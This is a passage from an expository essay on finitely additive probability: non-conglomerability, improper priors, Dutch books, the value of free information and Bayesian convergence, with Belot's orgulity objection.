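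Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, proved that such failures are general and found how large they can be. Every finitely additive probability is a mixture

P = (1 − β) × C + β × D,

where C is countably additive and D is purely finitely additive. The second term means that, however small a positive number we choose, D has a countable partition whose members have a total probability below it. De Finetti's lottery is purely finitely additive, since the single numbers have a total probability of zero. The weight β is unique.

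They show that, in any countable partition, an event's probability cannot exceed all its conditional probabilities, or fall short of them all, by more than β. If P covers a σ-field and takes infinitely many values, some event and some countable partition have a gap as close to β as we like. In Dubins's example, β is 1/2 and the lottery's probability falls by 1/2. If an agent starts out 99 per cent sure of the lottery, β is 0.99 and the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.

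The proof builds something like Dubins's example out of any such P. It takes an event with probability nearly β and cuts it into pieces whose probabilities add up to almost zero. It then groups these pieces with much more probable pieces from outside the event. The event is improbable given any of these groups. Each group has positive probability, so the agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to condition on null events. If P takes only finitely many values, no countably infinite partition of this kind exists, and Schervish and colleagues get the same result by conditioning on null events.

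For any finite list of partitions, some purely finitely additive probability is conglomerable in all of them. But mixing two probabilities can destroy this property. An agent that is certain of E, or one that is certain of the lottery, has conglomerable beliefs in the partition by displayed number, but an agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true does not. A small adjustment may not repair such beliefs. Dubins showed that, for some partitions, some finitely additive probabilities are not close to any that equal the average of their conditional probabilities.

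Some statistical methods have the same weakness. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) gives the example of Hill's rule, which treats the next observation as equally likely to fall into each of the intervals into which the earlier ones divide the number line. The rule is finitely additive and can fail conglomerability.

### Improper priors

Density-based updating can lead to foregone conclusions when the agent uses an improper prior, whose density has an infinite integral. Statisticians often choose one to express ignorance. For example, they may give an unknown mean θ the same density at every real number. If a reading x has a normal distribution around θ, the formal posterior for θ is a normal distribution around x with the same standard deviation. This is also the limit of the posteriors from normal priors as the prior variance goes to infinity.

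The lecture notes *Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* explain why a flat prior on the real line, if it represents a probability at all, represents one that is only finitely additive. The prior treats all intervals of length 1 alike, so each must have probability zero, but countably many of them cover the whole line, which has probability 1.

The notes work through an example from Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. X and Y are independent counts with Poisson distributions, in which a count of k has probability e^(−m)m^k/k! if the mean is m. The mean of X is θ and the mean of Y is λθ. The agent gives θ a Gamma(2,1) prior, with density θe^(−θ), and λ a flat prior over all positive numbers. It then observes Y = y. To get the posterior for θ, we multiply the priors by the likelihood and integrate over λ:

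θe^(−θ) × ∫ e^(−λθ)(λθ)^y / y! dλ = θe^(−θ) × 1/θ = e^(−θ).

This is a Gamma(1,1) distribution, and it doesn't depend on y. Every possible count therefore lowers the mean of θ from 2 to 1. It also changes what the agent expects of X:

| | Before observing Y | After any value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Density of θ | θe^(−θ) | e^(−θ) |
| Mean of θ | 2 | 1 |
| P(X = 2) | 3/16 | 1/8 |

An agent that buys a ticket on X = 2 at its prior price and sells it at its posterior price loses 1/16 for certain.

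We can see what goes wrong by cutting the flat prior off at λ = 1000, which makes it a proper uniform distribution. The posterior mean of θ is then about 1 + y/1000, so it is close to 1 after a count of 5 and about 3 after a count of 2,000. Its average over all counts is 2, which equals the prior mean. Counts of 10 or less have a total probability of only about 1 per cent. If we raise the cut-off, the posterior mean for any particular count gets closer to 1, but most of the probability moves to even larger counts, and the average stays at 2. The improper prior gives the correct limit of 1 for each count, but the average of these limits is 1 instead of 2.

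A prior named after Harold Jeffreys causes a subtler conflict. It gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution a joint density proportional to 1/σ. After any two readings from that distribution, the agent gives a probability of 0.50 to μ lying between them. But Buehler and Feddersen showed in 1963 that among pairs whose sum divided by their difference is between −1.5 and 1.5, μ lies between the readings with a probability above 0.518, for every μ and σ. An opponent who bets at even odds that μ lies between the readings whenever he sees such a pair therefore has an advantage.

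Changing variables can also alter the agent's unconditional beliefs. Suppose two positive quantities have a flat joint density. Factoring it by the usual rules gives the first quantity a flat density. But if we describe the same pair by the first quantity and the ratio of the two, the same rules give the first quantity a density proportional to its value. With proper densities, the choice between a difference and a ratio mattered only after the agent conditioned on a null event.

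Some improper priors avoid these problems. *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives conditions under which the formal posterior is coherent and applies them to translation models, where the unknown quantity only shifts the data along the line. It also gives an example of a countably additive model with a finitely additive prior for which no posterior exists. An agent therefore has to check its improper prior against the model it is using.

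### Betting on infinitely many tickets

The simplest argument for countable additivity is a Dutch book against de Finetti's lottery. The agent considers zero a fair price for each ticket, so it is willing to give a bookmaker a ticket on every number for free. One of the tickets is sure to win, so the agent loses 1.

De Finetti knew of this argument and answered it by requiring coherence only for finite sets of bets. A Dutch book argument assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. This isn't strictly true of people who dislike risk, but de Finetti thought it close enough for the finite rules, which need at most three small bets. He thought that assuming it for infinitely many bets begs the question. The agent values each ticket at 0 and the complete set at 1, so it can refuse to give away the complete set without contradicting any of its prices.

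Another objection is that the argument would also rule out a uniform distribution over an interval. An agent with that distribution considers zero a fair price for a ticket on each point, so a bookmaker could take all the tickets for nothing. In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran avoids this by using Brian Skyrms's idea that an agent need only accept bets at prices strictly in its favour. In the lottery, the bookmaker can pay 1/3 for the ticket on 1, 1/9 for the ticket on 2, 1/27 for the ticket on 3, and so on. He pays 1/2 altogether and wins 1. He can't do this for the points of an interval, because uncountably many positive payments have an infinite total. So the revised argument supports countable additivity and nothing stronger, provided the initial payments must have a finite total.

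Easwaran's version answers the charge that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop, but not de Finetti's objection to infinite sets of bets. Dubins's example is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a bookmaker who waits to see the number makes only two bets, while one who fixes all his bets in advance needs one for every number. De Finetti can still reply that his coherence requirement concerns prices offered at a single time, and that the agent need not trade at the later price.

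### Easwaran's comparative principle

Easwaran also gives an argument that doesn't involve betting. It relies on his comparative principle, adapted from Alexander Pruss, that one probability function cannot give every member of a partition a higher value than another does. A lottery could use coin tosses to give each number n probability 1/2^n. Every ticket would have a better chance in this lottery than in de Finetti's, so every ticket-holder would prefer it, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran finds this absurd, and since everyone accepts that the coin lottery is possible, he rejects de Finetti's.

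The principle rules out all merely finitely additive probabilities. If the probabilities in a countable partition add up to less than 1, we can raise all of them by dividing the missing amount among them. The principle doesn't rule out a uniform distribution over an interval, because no real-valued probability can be positive at every point in the interval.

A defender of de Finetti's lottery can reply that comparing single tickets leaves out infinite sets of tickets. The numbers above 10 have a total probability of 1 in that lottery but only 1/1024 in the coin lottery, so someone who held all of those tickets would much prefer de Finetti's.

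*Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2021) proves that for a partition whose members all have positive probability, the comparative principle holds exactly when every event's probability is the weighted average of its conditional probabilities. This requirement is stronger than conglomerability. People who reject countable additivity already accept failures of conglomerability, so Stewart and Nielsen expect the principle to do little to persuade them.

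To show that the requirement is stronger, they change Dubins's example so that lottery b gives every number except 1 a positive probability, but with a total below 1. Lottery a gives the number n the probability 2^(−n), and the agent considers the two lotteries equally likely. The probabilities of b are such that

P(a given n) = 1/2 + 1/2^n.

After the number 1, a has probability 1. After 2 it has probability 3/4, after 3 it has 5/8, and so on towards 1/2. These beliefs satisfy conglomerability in this partition because the infimum of the probabilities above is 1/2, which is also the prior probability of a. Yet every number would raise the probability of a. So an agent whose beliefs satisfy conglomerability can sometimes foresee which way its probability will move, but can't foresee that it will move that way by at least some fixed positive amount.

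Stewart and Nielsen also think the charge of arbitrariness returns. An agent satisfies the comparative principle in every partition exactly when she satisfies conglomerability in every countable one, and we can ask why only countable partitions should matter. Countably additive agents with full conditional probabilities have similar trouble in uncountable partitions, such as the great circles. Someone who accepts foregone conclusions about great circles needs a reason to object to them in Dubins's example. One possible reason is that the great circles have probability zero, whereas Dubins's agent conditions using only the ratio formula.

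### Howson's rule about certainty

Howson defends the rule that if each of countably many events has probability 1, then so does the event that they all occur. This rule is weaker than countable additivity. He bases it on the old idea that if premises are certain, so is whatever follows from them. Finite additivity guarantees this in ordinary first-order logic, because any conclusion that follows from infinitely many premises also follows from finitely many of them. This is no longer true once the language lets "and" and "or" join infinitely many sentences.

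Howson's rule excludes de Finetti's lottery, because "the number is not 1", "the number is not 2" and so on each have probability 1 but can't all be true. It excludes Vovk's null event for the same reason. In Dubins's example, "if X = i, then E" has probability 1 for every i, so by the rule all of these statements together have probability 1. Since X must have some value, E would have probability 1, but the agent gave it 1/2.

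Howson doesn't extend the rule to uncountably many events, since that would exclude continuous distributions. He argues that nobody measures a real number exactly, and that we can divide an interval into at most countably many smaller intervals. He leaves open whether we should adopt countable additivity itself.

His rule is attractive, but it doesn't always prevent foregone conclusions. Suppose an agent has opinions only about the displayed number, not about which machine produced it. The agent gives every set of numbers the average of the set's probabilities under the coin machine and the lottery. Every number has a positive probability, so only the set of all numbers has probability 1, and the rule holds trivially.

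Suppose also that the lottery gives the powers of 2 a total probability of zero, which matches how rare they become among large numbers. The probability that X is not a power of 2 is then about 0.59. The agent will learn which of these blocks contains X: 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, and so on. Each block begins with a power of 2, which the coin machine makes more probable than the rest of the block combined. The lottery adds no probability to any block, because each block is finite. Whichever block the agent learns, the probability that X is not a power of 2 falls from 0.59 to below 1/2. The agent could avoid breaking Howson's rule by having no opinion about the machines, but would still face a foregone conclusion.

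### Can a computer have such beliefs?

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild considers a program with unlimited time and memory that reads a possibly endless description of an event. The program must output the event's probability to any required accuracy after reading finitely much of the description. He concludes that no program can do this for a merely finitely additive probability on a countably generated family of events. Since an agent has no duty to do what it cannot, he argues that bounded agents should have countably additive beliefs.

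The set of even numbers shows how the argument works for de Finetti's lottery. After reading finitely much of the set's description, the program knows only that some numbers are in the set and some others are not. This information also fits a finite set, which has probability 0 in the lottery, and a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, which has probability 1. Whatever the program outputs, it will be badly wrong for some set whose description begins the same way.

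The result depends on how the program receives its events. Lopez-Wild describes each event by simpler sets that it contains or that contain it, following the order topology. He recognises that this is the obvious step to question in the proof, and defends it as the most common choice for ordered sets. But suppose that the agent considers only sets of whole numbers that are finite or leave out finitely many numbers. A program can then receive each set as a finite list, with a label that tells it whether the list contains the members or the exceptions. It outputs 0 for a list of members and 1 for a list of exceptions. These probabilities are merely finitely additive and very easy to compute, although the family of sets is countably generated. The program can't extend them to every set of whole numbers. De Finetti's theorem establishes that such an extension exists, but not how to construct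 it.

The principle that agents have no duty to do the impossible is also a problem for defenders of countable additivity. Ackerman and colleagues showed that no program can condition every computable distribution on every exact value, so some agents with countably additive beliefs cannot compute their own posteriors.

Computability does not protect an agent from Dubins's example either. The agent needs only the probabilities of "E and X = i" and "not-E and X = i", which are 2^(−(i+1)) and 0 respectively, to reach its foregone conclusion. The Poisson example is just as easy to compute, since the posterior density is e^(−θ) for every count. A program can represent these beliefs, apply the usual rules to them, and compute in advance that every possible observation would move them the same way.

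## How a finitely additive agent could update, and when it would pay not to look

An agent that knows in advance that any number on the screen will make it certain of E has to decide whether to look. For most agents this decision is easy, because free information never lowers expected utility, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. But Good's proof fails in Dubins's example, where the agent would pay to keep the screen covered.

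### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one of finitely many acts, either now or after seeing the result of a free experiment. The result will be one of B₁, …, Bₙ, each with positive probability. "Free" means that looking doesn't itself lower the agent's utility or change the acts or their payoffs. Let EU(f) be the expected utility of act f now, EU(f given Bᵢ) its expected utility after the agent conditionalises on Bᵢ, and f* the best act now.

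After Bᵢ, the agent picks the act that is then best, which must be at least as good as f* by its new beliefs. If we multiply by P(Bᵢ) and add over all the results, we get

Σ P(Bᵢ) × max EU(f given Bᵢ) ≥ Σ P(Bᵢ) × EU(f* given Bᵢ) = EU(f*).

The left-hand side is the present value of looking first, and EU(f*) is the value of choosing now. Looking is strictly better unless f* would still be a best act after every result.

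The inequality requires only that a maximum be at least as large as any single value. The final equality depends on the law of total probability, which says that an expected value is the average of the conditional expected values, weighted by the probabilities of the results. This law also justifies treating the left-hand side as the present value of looking.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins 1 if that horse wins and loses 2 otherwise, so each bet is worth −0.5 and the agent does best not to bet. The agent can also hear a free and accurate weather report. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, and A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, while B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. After the report, a bet on the favoured horse is worth 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25, so the agent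 should be willing to pay up to 0.25 for the report. The law of total probability holds here. A bet on A is worth 0.25 after "rain" and −1.25 after "sunshine", and the average is −0.5, its value before the report.

The proof also works for countably many results if the agent's beliefs are countably additive, because the probabilities of the results then add up to 1. For a continuous reading, Kolmogorov's integral equation plays the same role.

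### Two bets on Dubins's example

In Dubins's example, the agent gives probability 1/2 each to E, under which coin tosses produce the number, and to de Finetti's lottery. In 1996, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld considered what happens if the agent has to take one of two bets:

| | Payoff if E | Payoff if not-E | Value now | Value after any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
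| Bet 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the agent chooses now, it takes bet 2, which it values at 0. If it looks first, it will take bet 1 whatever number it sees, and it currently values bet 1 at −0.5. So it would pay up to 0.5 to avoid seeing the number.

Bet 1 pays 2 more than bet 2 if E is true and 3 less if E is false. Switching to bet 1 gains 1/2 × 2 = 1 on the half of the probability that belongs to individual numbers, where E is certain. It loses 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 on the half that belongs only to the lottery as a whole. Good's sum includes only the first half, so it leaves out the loss.

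By the same calculation, the loss from free information cannot exceed the missing probability multiplied by the largest difference between the payoffs of two acts. If the numbers had a total probability of 0.999 and payoffs never differed by more than 3, the agent could lose at most 0.003 by looking.

In a large finite lottery, by contrast, looking helps the agent. With 1,000 tickets, the agent takes bet 1 after any number up to 9 and bet 2 after larger numbers, because a coin is unlikely to need ten or more tosses. Looking is worth about 0.98. With a million tickets, the agent switches to bet 2 only above 19, and looking is worth more than 0.9999. As the number of tickets grows, the value of looking approaches 1 and the switching point keeps rising. In the infinite lottery there is no switching point, so the agent always takes bet 1 and the value of looking drops to −0.5.

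Improper priors can make information unwelcome in the same way. In the Poisson example from the last section, observing the other count always lowers the probability that X = 2 from 3/16 to 1/8. Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 0.15 that pays 1 if X = 2. Before seeing the other count, the agent would buy the ticket, with an expected gain of 0.0375. After seeing it, the agent would refuse, so looking at the free data costs the agent that expected gain.

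### Accepting that information can be unwelcome

The agent could keep conditionalising and avoid looking when it foresees a loss. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever allow an agent to pay to avoid free data. In a passage Neth quotes, they write that if a theory should never allow this, the only suitable one they know is Bayesian decision theory with "a single countably-additive proper prior". That requirement excludes sets of probabilities, the prior in Dubins's example, and improper priors.

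Neth rejects the requirement because Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise. A stroke could prevent it from doing so, for example, and the agent has no grounds for ruling this out. In the horse race, suppose the agent assigns probability q to misinterpreting the weather report and backing the wrong horse. Hearing the report and then betting is worth 0.25 − 1.5q, which is negative when q is above 1/6. The agent should then refuse the report, even if it would have interpreted it correctly.

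This shows that refusing free information is not always irrational, but it gives little support to the agent in Dubins's example. The agent at the races is worried about making a mistake, whereas Dubins's agent expects to see the number correctly and update by the rule it accepts. If Dubins's agent thinks becoming certain of E is the right response to every number, it is hard to see why the agent should pay to avoid that response. If it thinks the response is wrong, it has a reason to change its rule.

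Avoiding information may also be impossible. An agent that accidentally glimpses the number 3 will take bet 1, although a moment earlier it would have paid to prevent this.

### Howson and Huisman on conditionalisation

Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, accepted de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity and concluded that we must give up conditionalisation as a general rule. He later called the rule self-defeating in examples like Dubins's.

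His argument uses a version of van Fraassen's reflection principle. If an agent will update by a sound method, it should now give E a probability of p, conditional on its new probability for E being p. The agent in Dubins's example is certain that conditionalising will give E a probability of 1. Conditioning on something already certain changes nothing, so the principle requires the agent to give E a probability of 1 now. But the agent did nothing wrong in starting at 1/2, so Howson inferred that conditionalising is not a sound method here.

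Leendert Huisman replied that every other way of updating also conflicts with reflection, so the conflict is between reflection and finite additivity. A short argument supports him. Suppose the agent plans to give E a probability of only 0.9 after seeing the number 3. It will also be certain that the number is 3, so it could come to hold these beliefs only by seeing 3. Its present probability for E, given that it will hold them, is therefore its probability for E given the number 3. That probability is 1, but reflection requires 0.9.

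Conditionalisation passes this test for each number separately. It violates reflection only when the agent considers all the numbers together and notes that its new probability for E is certain to be 1. An agent could therefore keep a version of reflection based on complete sets of beliefs and reject the version based only on the new probability of E. Huisman rejects one version of reflection and modifies another to make it consistent with both finite additivity and conditionalisation. This removes the inconsistency, but the agent still prefers not to look.

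Changing the rule also exposes the agent to a Dutch book like the one for the faulty gauge. If the agent would give E a probability of 0.9 after seeing the number 3, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on E for 1, valid only if the number is 3, and buy the ticket back for 0.90 when 3 appears. The agent then loses 0.10 with probability 1/16. A side bet turns this into a sure loss of 0.00625.

An agent that remembers the number it saw can therefore lose money however it updates. If it becomes certain of E after every number, it can lose almost 0.50 on a lottery ticket, as in the last section. If it doesn't become certain of E after some number, the bookmaker can use that number to make it lose money. This is a strong reason to blame the agent's prior rather than its updating rule.

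Howson himself eventually came to this view. In *Beyond finite additivity*, he calls giving up conditionalisation "a strategy of despair", because conditionalisation is how Bayesians learn from experience. He now blames de Finetti's lottery and excludes it with his rule about certainty, although that rule doesn't prevent every foregone conclusion.

### De Finetti's betting plan

De Finetti suggested choosing a betting plan before seeing the number. The agent picks a whole number i, bets on E if the displayed number is at most i, and bets against E otherwise. Suppose it wins 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong.

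If E is true, the number is above i with probability 2^(−i), so the expected gain is 1 − 2 × 2^(−i). If the number comes from the lottery, it is above i with probability 1, so the expected gain is 1. Averaging the two gives 1 − 2^(−i).

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Bet on E up to 1, against it above 1 | 0.5 |
| Bet on E up to 5, against it above 5 | 0.969 |
| Bet on E up to 10, against it above 10 | 0.999 |
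| Always bet on E | 0 |

An agent that follows its posterior always bets on E, so any of de Finetti's plans would be better. For the two bets from 1996, taking bet 1 when the number is at most i and bet 2 when it is above i is also worth 1 − 2^(−i). Learning the number is therefore valuable to an agent that can commit to a plan. More generally, a free look cannot make a committed agent worse off, because one of its available plans is to ignore the result and do whatever is best now.

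However, there is no best plan. Raising the limit from i to i + 1 always adds 2^(−(i+1)) to the expected gain, but removing the limit altogether would return the expected gain to 0. Howson writes that the gain from these plans has no upper bound, but with fixed stakes it never reaches 1. An agent content to come close to 1 can set the limit at 10 and fall short by less than 0.001.

Keeping to the plan is harder. Suppose the limit is 10 and the screen shows 11. By the ratio formula, the agent should now be certain of E, but it has committed to betting against E. From its new point of view, that bet is a sure loss of 1. The agent knows in advance that the probability of seeing a number above 10 is slightly more than 1/2, so it can't ignore this possibility. It also can't dismiss the temptation to change its mind as a simple failure of will, since it would be following the ratio formula.

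The agent could avoid the temptation by asking a friend to look at the screen and report only whether the number is above 10. This experiment has two results, so Good's theorem applies. If the number is at most 10, the agent becomes certain of E. If it is above 10, the probability of E falls to

(1/2 × 1/1024) / (1/2 × 1/1024 + 1/2) = 1/1025.

In both cases, the agent wants to follow de Finetti's plan, so it should be willing to pay for the friend's report, but it would also pay to avoid learning the exact number.

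If the agent has already seen the number, it could still update as if it had heard only the friend's report. After 11, it would then give E a probability of 1/1025, contrary to the ratio formula. A bookmaker can exploit this just as he exploited the agent that gave E a probability of 0.9 after 3. But the numbers from 11 to a million have a total probability below 1/2048, so even if he uses all of them, he can secure less than 0.0005 for each ticket that pays 1. He could win almost 0.50 from an agent that conditionalises on the number. In practice, an agent that wants to keep its prior seems to lose least by ignoring some of the information, although its beliefs don't determine where to put the limit.

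### Heath and Sudderth's coherence

David Heath and William Sudderth defined coherence as a requirement on the prior and the posterior together. For the experiment the agent will observe, the present expected value of every bet must equal the average of its expected values after the possible results. Good's proof requires only this equality, so free data from that experiment can never lower the agent's expected utility, even if the agent's beliefs are only finitely additive.

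A flat prior for the mean θ of a normal distribution meets the requirement. Suppose the agent will observe a reading with a standard deviation of 1 and is offered a bet that θ lies within 1 of the reading. For any value of θ, the agent wins this bet with a probability of about 0.68. After any reading, the posterior gives the same probability of winning. So the agent values the bet the same before and after looking. In Dubins's example, by contrast, the agent values bet 1 at −0.5 before looking but at 1 after seeing any number.

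Conglomerability for events alone is a weaker requirement and doesn't always protect the agent. In Stewart and Nielsen's example of two equally likely lotteries, seeing the number n changes the probability of lottery a from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2^n. These beliefs satisfy conglomerability for events in the partition by number. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a is the true lottery. If b is the true lottery, the bet loses (2^(n−1) + 1)/(2^(n−1) − 1) for each number n from 2 onwards, so it loses 3 when the number is 2. The bet's expected value is 1 after the agent sees 1, and exactly 0 after any other number. But before the agent looks, it is about −0.12. If a bookmaker adds a fixed payment of 0.05, the agent will refuse the bet before looking but accept it after seeing any number.

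Heath and Sudderth's requirement excludes such beliefs, but it covers only experiments that the agent will observe, so the agent has to know which those are. If the agent in Dubins's example doesn't expect to see the number, it can give E a probability of 1/2 without violating the requirement. If someone then announces that a screen will display the number, the agent's beliefs become incoherent, even though the announcement is no evidence about which machine produced the number. The requirement is more useful for a statistician who has already chosen an experiment than for an agent that may observe almost anything.

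An agent could instead require countable additivity, which guarantees the equality for every countable partition. However, Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss the concern that some settings have finitely additive probabilities but no countably additive ones.

### Prediction by ranks

The choice of experiment also matters for conformal prediction, a method for attaching ranges to the predictions of statistical and machine-learning models. The method assumes that the readings are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. If there are no ties, the next reading is equally likely to have any rank when ranked with the earlier ones. With nine earlier readings, the probability that the next is no higher than the largest of them is 9/10.

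This probability is an average over all the sets of nine readings that could have occurred. An agent that follows Hill's rule also adopts it as its belief after seeing nine particular readings. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* proves that any agent that keeps turning ranks into beliefs this way as data arrive violates conglomerability. It also proves that no countably additive, exchangeable distribution has these beliefs as its conditional probabilities.

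The case of two readings shows why. Suppose that Y₁ and Y₂ are exchangeable and never equal, and that, whatever the value of Y₁, Y₂ has a probability of 1/2 of being higher. Choose any number c and consider the cases in which Y₁ is above c. Under countable additivity, Y₂ is higher than Y₁ in half of these cases, measured by probability, and lower in the other half. By exchangeability, the orders c < Y₁ < Y₂ and c < Y₂ < Y₁ are equally probable. The cases in which Y₂ lies between c and Y₁ therefore account for all the probability of the second half, so the probability that Y₁ is above c while Y₂ is at or below c is zero.

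The two readings therefore have probability zero of lying on opposite sides of c. But any two different numbers have a fraction between them, and there are only countably many fractions, so under countable additivity the readings would be equal with probability 1. This contradicts the assumption that they never are. A merely finitely additive agent can avoid the contradiction by treating fractions like the tickets in de Finetti's lottery, giving each one probability zero of separating the readings while remaining certain that some fraction will.

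The paper credits Heath and Sudderth with the result that failures of conglomerability expose an agent to a Dutch book of countably many bets. It recommends conformal prediction as a final check and a countably additive model for beliefs that the agent will update or reuse. This seems sensible for an agent that has to decide whether to collect more data, since Good's theorem may not apply to beliefs based on ranks. These problems don't arise for someone who only needs a range that contains the next reading nine times out of ten.

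### Sets of probabilities

Free information can also be unwelcome to an agent that doesn't know which of several probability assignments is right and so uses them all. *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) gives an example with two tosses of a fair coin that may depend on each other. Each toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but the probability p that both do could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Under the ratio formula, the second toss has a probability of 2p of landing heads if the first lands heads, and 1 − 2p if the first lands tails. So whatever the agent sees, its probability for heads on the second toss widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, which is called dilation. Caprio and Seidenfeld also prove that in an experiment with finitely many possible results, conditioning cannot narrow the range after every result.

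Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the second toss lands heads, and the agent judges each choice by its lowest expected value. Before the first toss, buying the ticket is worth 0.10 under every assignment, so the agent should buy it. After the agent sees the first toss, buying could be worth as little as −0.40, so it refuses. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.10 to choose without seeing the first toss. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such an agent can do better by ignoring information, even information relevant to what it wants to predict.

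Countable additivity doesn't help here, because there are only four outcomes and every assignment in the set obeys the law of total probability. The loss comes from how the agent chooses. The lowest value comes from p = 0 after heads and from p = 1/2 after tails, but no single assignment gives the lowest value in both cases. If the agent commits, before looking, to buying the ticket, it keeps the expected gain of 0.10.

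## Learning from endless data under each kind of additivity

Each foregone conclusion in the last two sections came from a single experiment. An agent that keeps observing might hope that enough data will make up for an odd prior. A theorem by Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob gives every countably additive agent grounds for this hope, at least according to the agent's own probabilities. Merely finitely additive agents have the same assurance only in some cases.

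### The convergence theorem

An agent watches an endless sequence of coin tosses. It gives every finite sequence of results a positive probability, so the ratio formula always applies. Let H be a hypothesis that the whole sequence would settle, such as "heads comes up infinitely often", and let Pₙ(H) be the agent's probability for H after n tosses. If the agent is countably additive, then

P(Pₙ(H) tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1.

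The theorem doesn't cover questions that the tosses leave open. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

The proof starts with an event E that finitely many tosses settle and that agrees with H except on a set S of probability 0.0001. Countable additivity guarantees that such an event exists. After those tosses, the agent knows whether E occurred, so if the actual sequence is outside S, the agent's probability for H is wrong by at most its current probability for S. That probability may first rise above 0.01 after any of various initial runs of tosses. No two of these runs can both occur, and S makes up more than 1 per cent of the probability of each, so their total probability is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. With a probability of nearly 0.99, the agent therefore ends up within 0.01 of the truth and stays there. The argument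 requires countable additivity to find E, to add up the probabilities of infinitely many runs, and to combine the results for smaller and smaller errors.

The failure set for H is the set of sequences on which the agent's probability for H does not tend to the truth. Suppose an agent spreads its prior uniformly over a coin's possible biases. It is then certain that the frequency of heads will tend to a limit, and no finite number of tosses can change this. But the tosses might give one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of heads is then 1/3 at the end of every block of tails and about 2/3 at the end of every block of heads after the first, so it has no limit. Because the agent remains certain that there is a limit, this sequence is in the failure set for that hypothesis.

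This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent's prior gave such sequences a total probability of zero. Someone who suspected a machine of producing the blocks would not assign them zero. As Sterkenburg and de Heide note, convergence results apply only if the assumptions in the prior hold, so they don't help an agent whose hypotheses exclude the truth.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot argues that the theorem is a liability for Bayesians because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His argument has five premises:

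1. Some questions stay open whatever finite data the agent sees.
2. An agent can keep an open mind about such a question, so that some further data would always bring its probability to 1/2 or more, and other data would bring it below 1/2.
3. For any such agent, the failure set is "typical" in a topological sense.
4. A countably additive agent must give the failure set probability zero.
5. It can be reasonable to give a typical kind of failure a positive probability.

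It follows that the theory forbids a reasonable opinion.

A small example illustrates the first two premises. A machine tosses a fair coin, and the agent gives probability 1/2 to its running for ever. Otherwise, the machine breaks down after n tosses, with probability 1/2^n, and shows only tails from then on. The agent wants to know whether heads will ever stop. Suppose that heads comes up on tosses 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, and on no others:

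| After toss | Probability that heads will stop |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.004 |
| 26 | 0.997 |
| 27 | 0.000000015 |
| 80 | 0.99999999 |

Belot shows that anyone who controls the data can keep an open-minded agent swinging between near certainty that heads will stop appearing and near certainty that it won't, even though heads never stops. They do this by alternately showing data that raise and lower the agent's probability that heads will stop. An agent that isn't open-minded can also fail, because once some finite data have irrevocably fixed its answer, there are continuations on which that answer is wrong.

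For premise 3, a set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to a finite string that no sequence in the set starts with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and typical if its complement is meagre. These definitions correspond to a game in which two players take turns adding results to a growing sequence. The second player can guarantee that the sequence stays out of a set exactly when the set is meagre. If the agent is open-minded, the second player can produce endless swings whatever the first player does.

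Belot also complains that the agent is as confident of succeeding here as in learning a coin's bias, which is much easier. But learning chances can be hard too. David Freedman showed that when each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors lead to the truth only for a meagre set of hypotheses, even though these priors exclude no region of hypotheses.

### Is a typical failure a likely one?

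In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object that topology is a poor guide to belief. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency of heads keeps returning to values near 0 and to values near 1. The second player can ensure this by adding a huge run of heads on one turn and an even longer run of tails on the next. An agent that gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain of these swings, whatever it saw. Even a milder rule that only forbids giving a meagre set probability 1 would rule out an agent that believes its coin is fair, because that agent is certain that the frequency tends to 1/2.

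Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot needs neither rule. Belot accuses Bayesians of "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty", so he has to show only that modesty is permissible. De Finetti's defence of his lottery had the same form. This is a better reading of Belot, but premise 5 still needs a reason to connect typical failures with likely ones. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy for the view that topology is irrelevant to belief. In the machine example, the obvious criticism of the agent is that it left out the hypothesis that heads falls on powers of 3, and that criticism does not depend on the topological size of the agent's failure set.

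Huttegger defended the theorem in 2015 by arguing that, in the limit, the agent would have made every observation, so convergence on questions about observations is a minimal requirement for learning from experience. The argument is convincing about the limit, but the agent never reaches it, and the theorem puts no bound on how long the agent may remain badly wrong.

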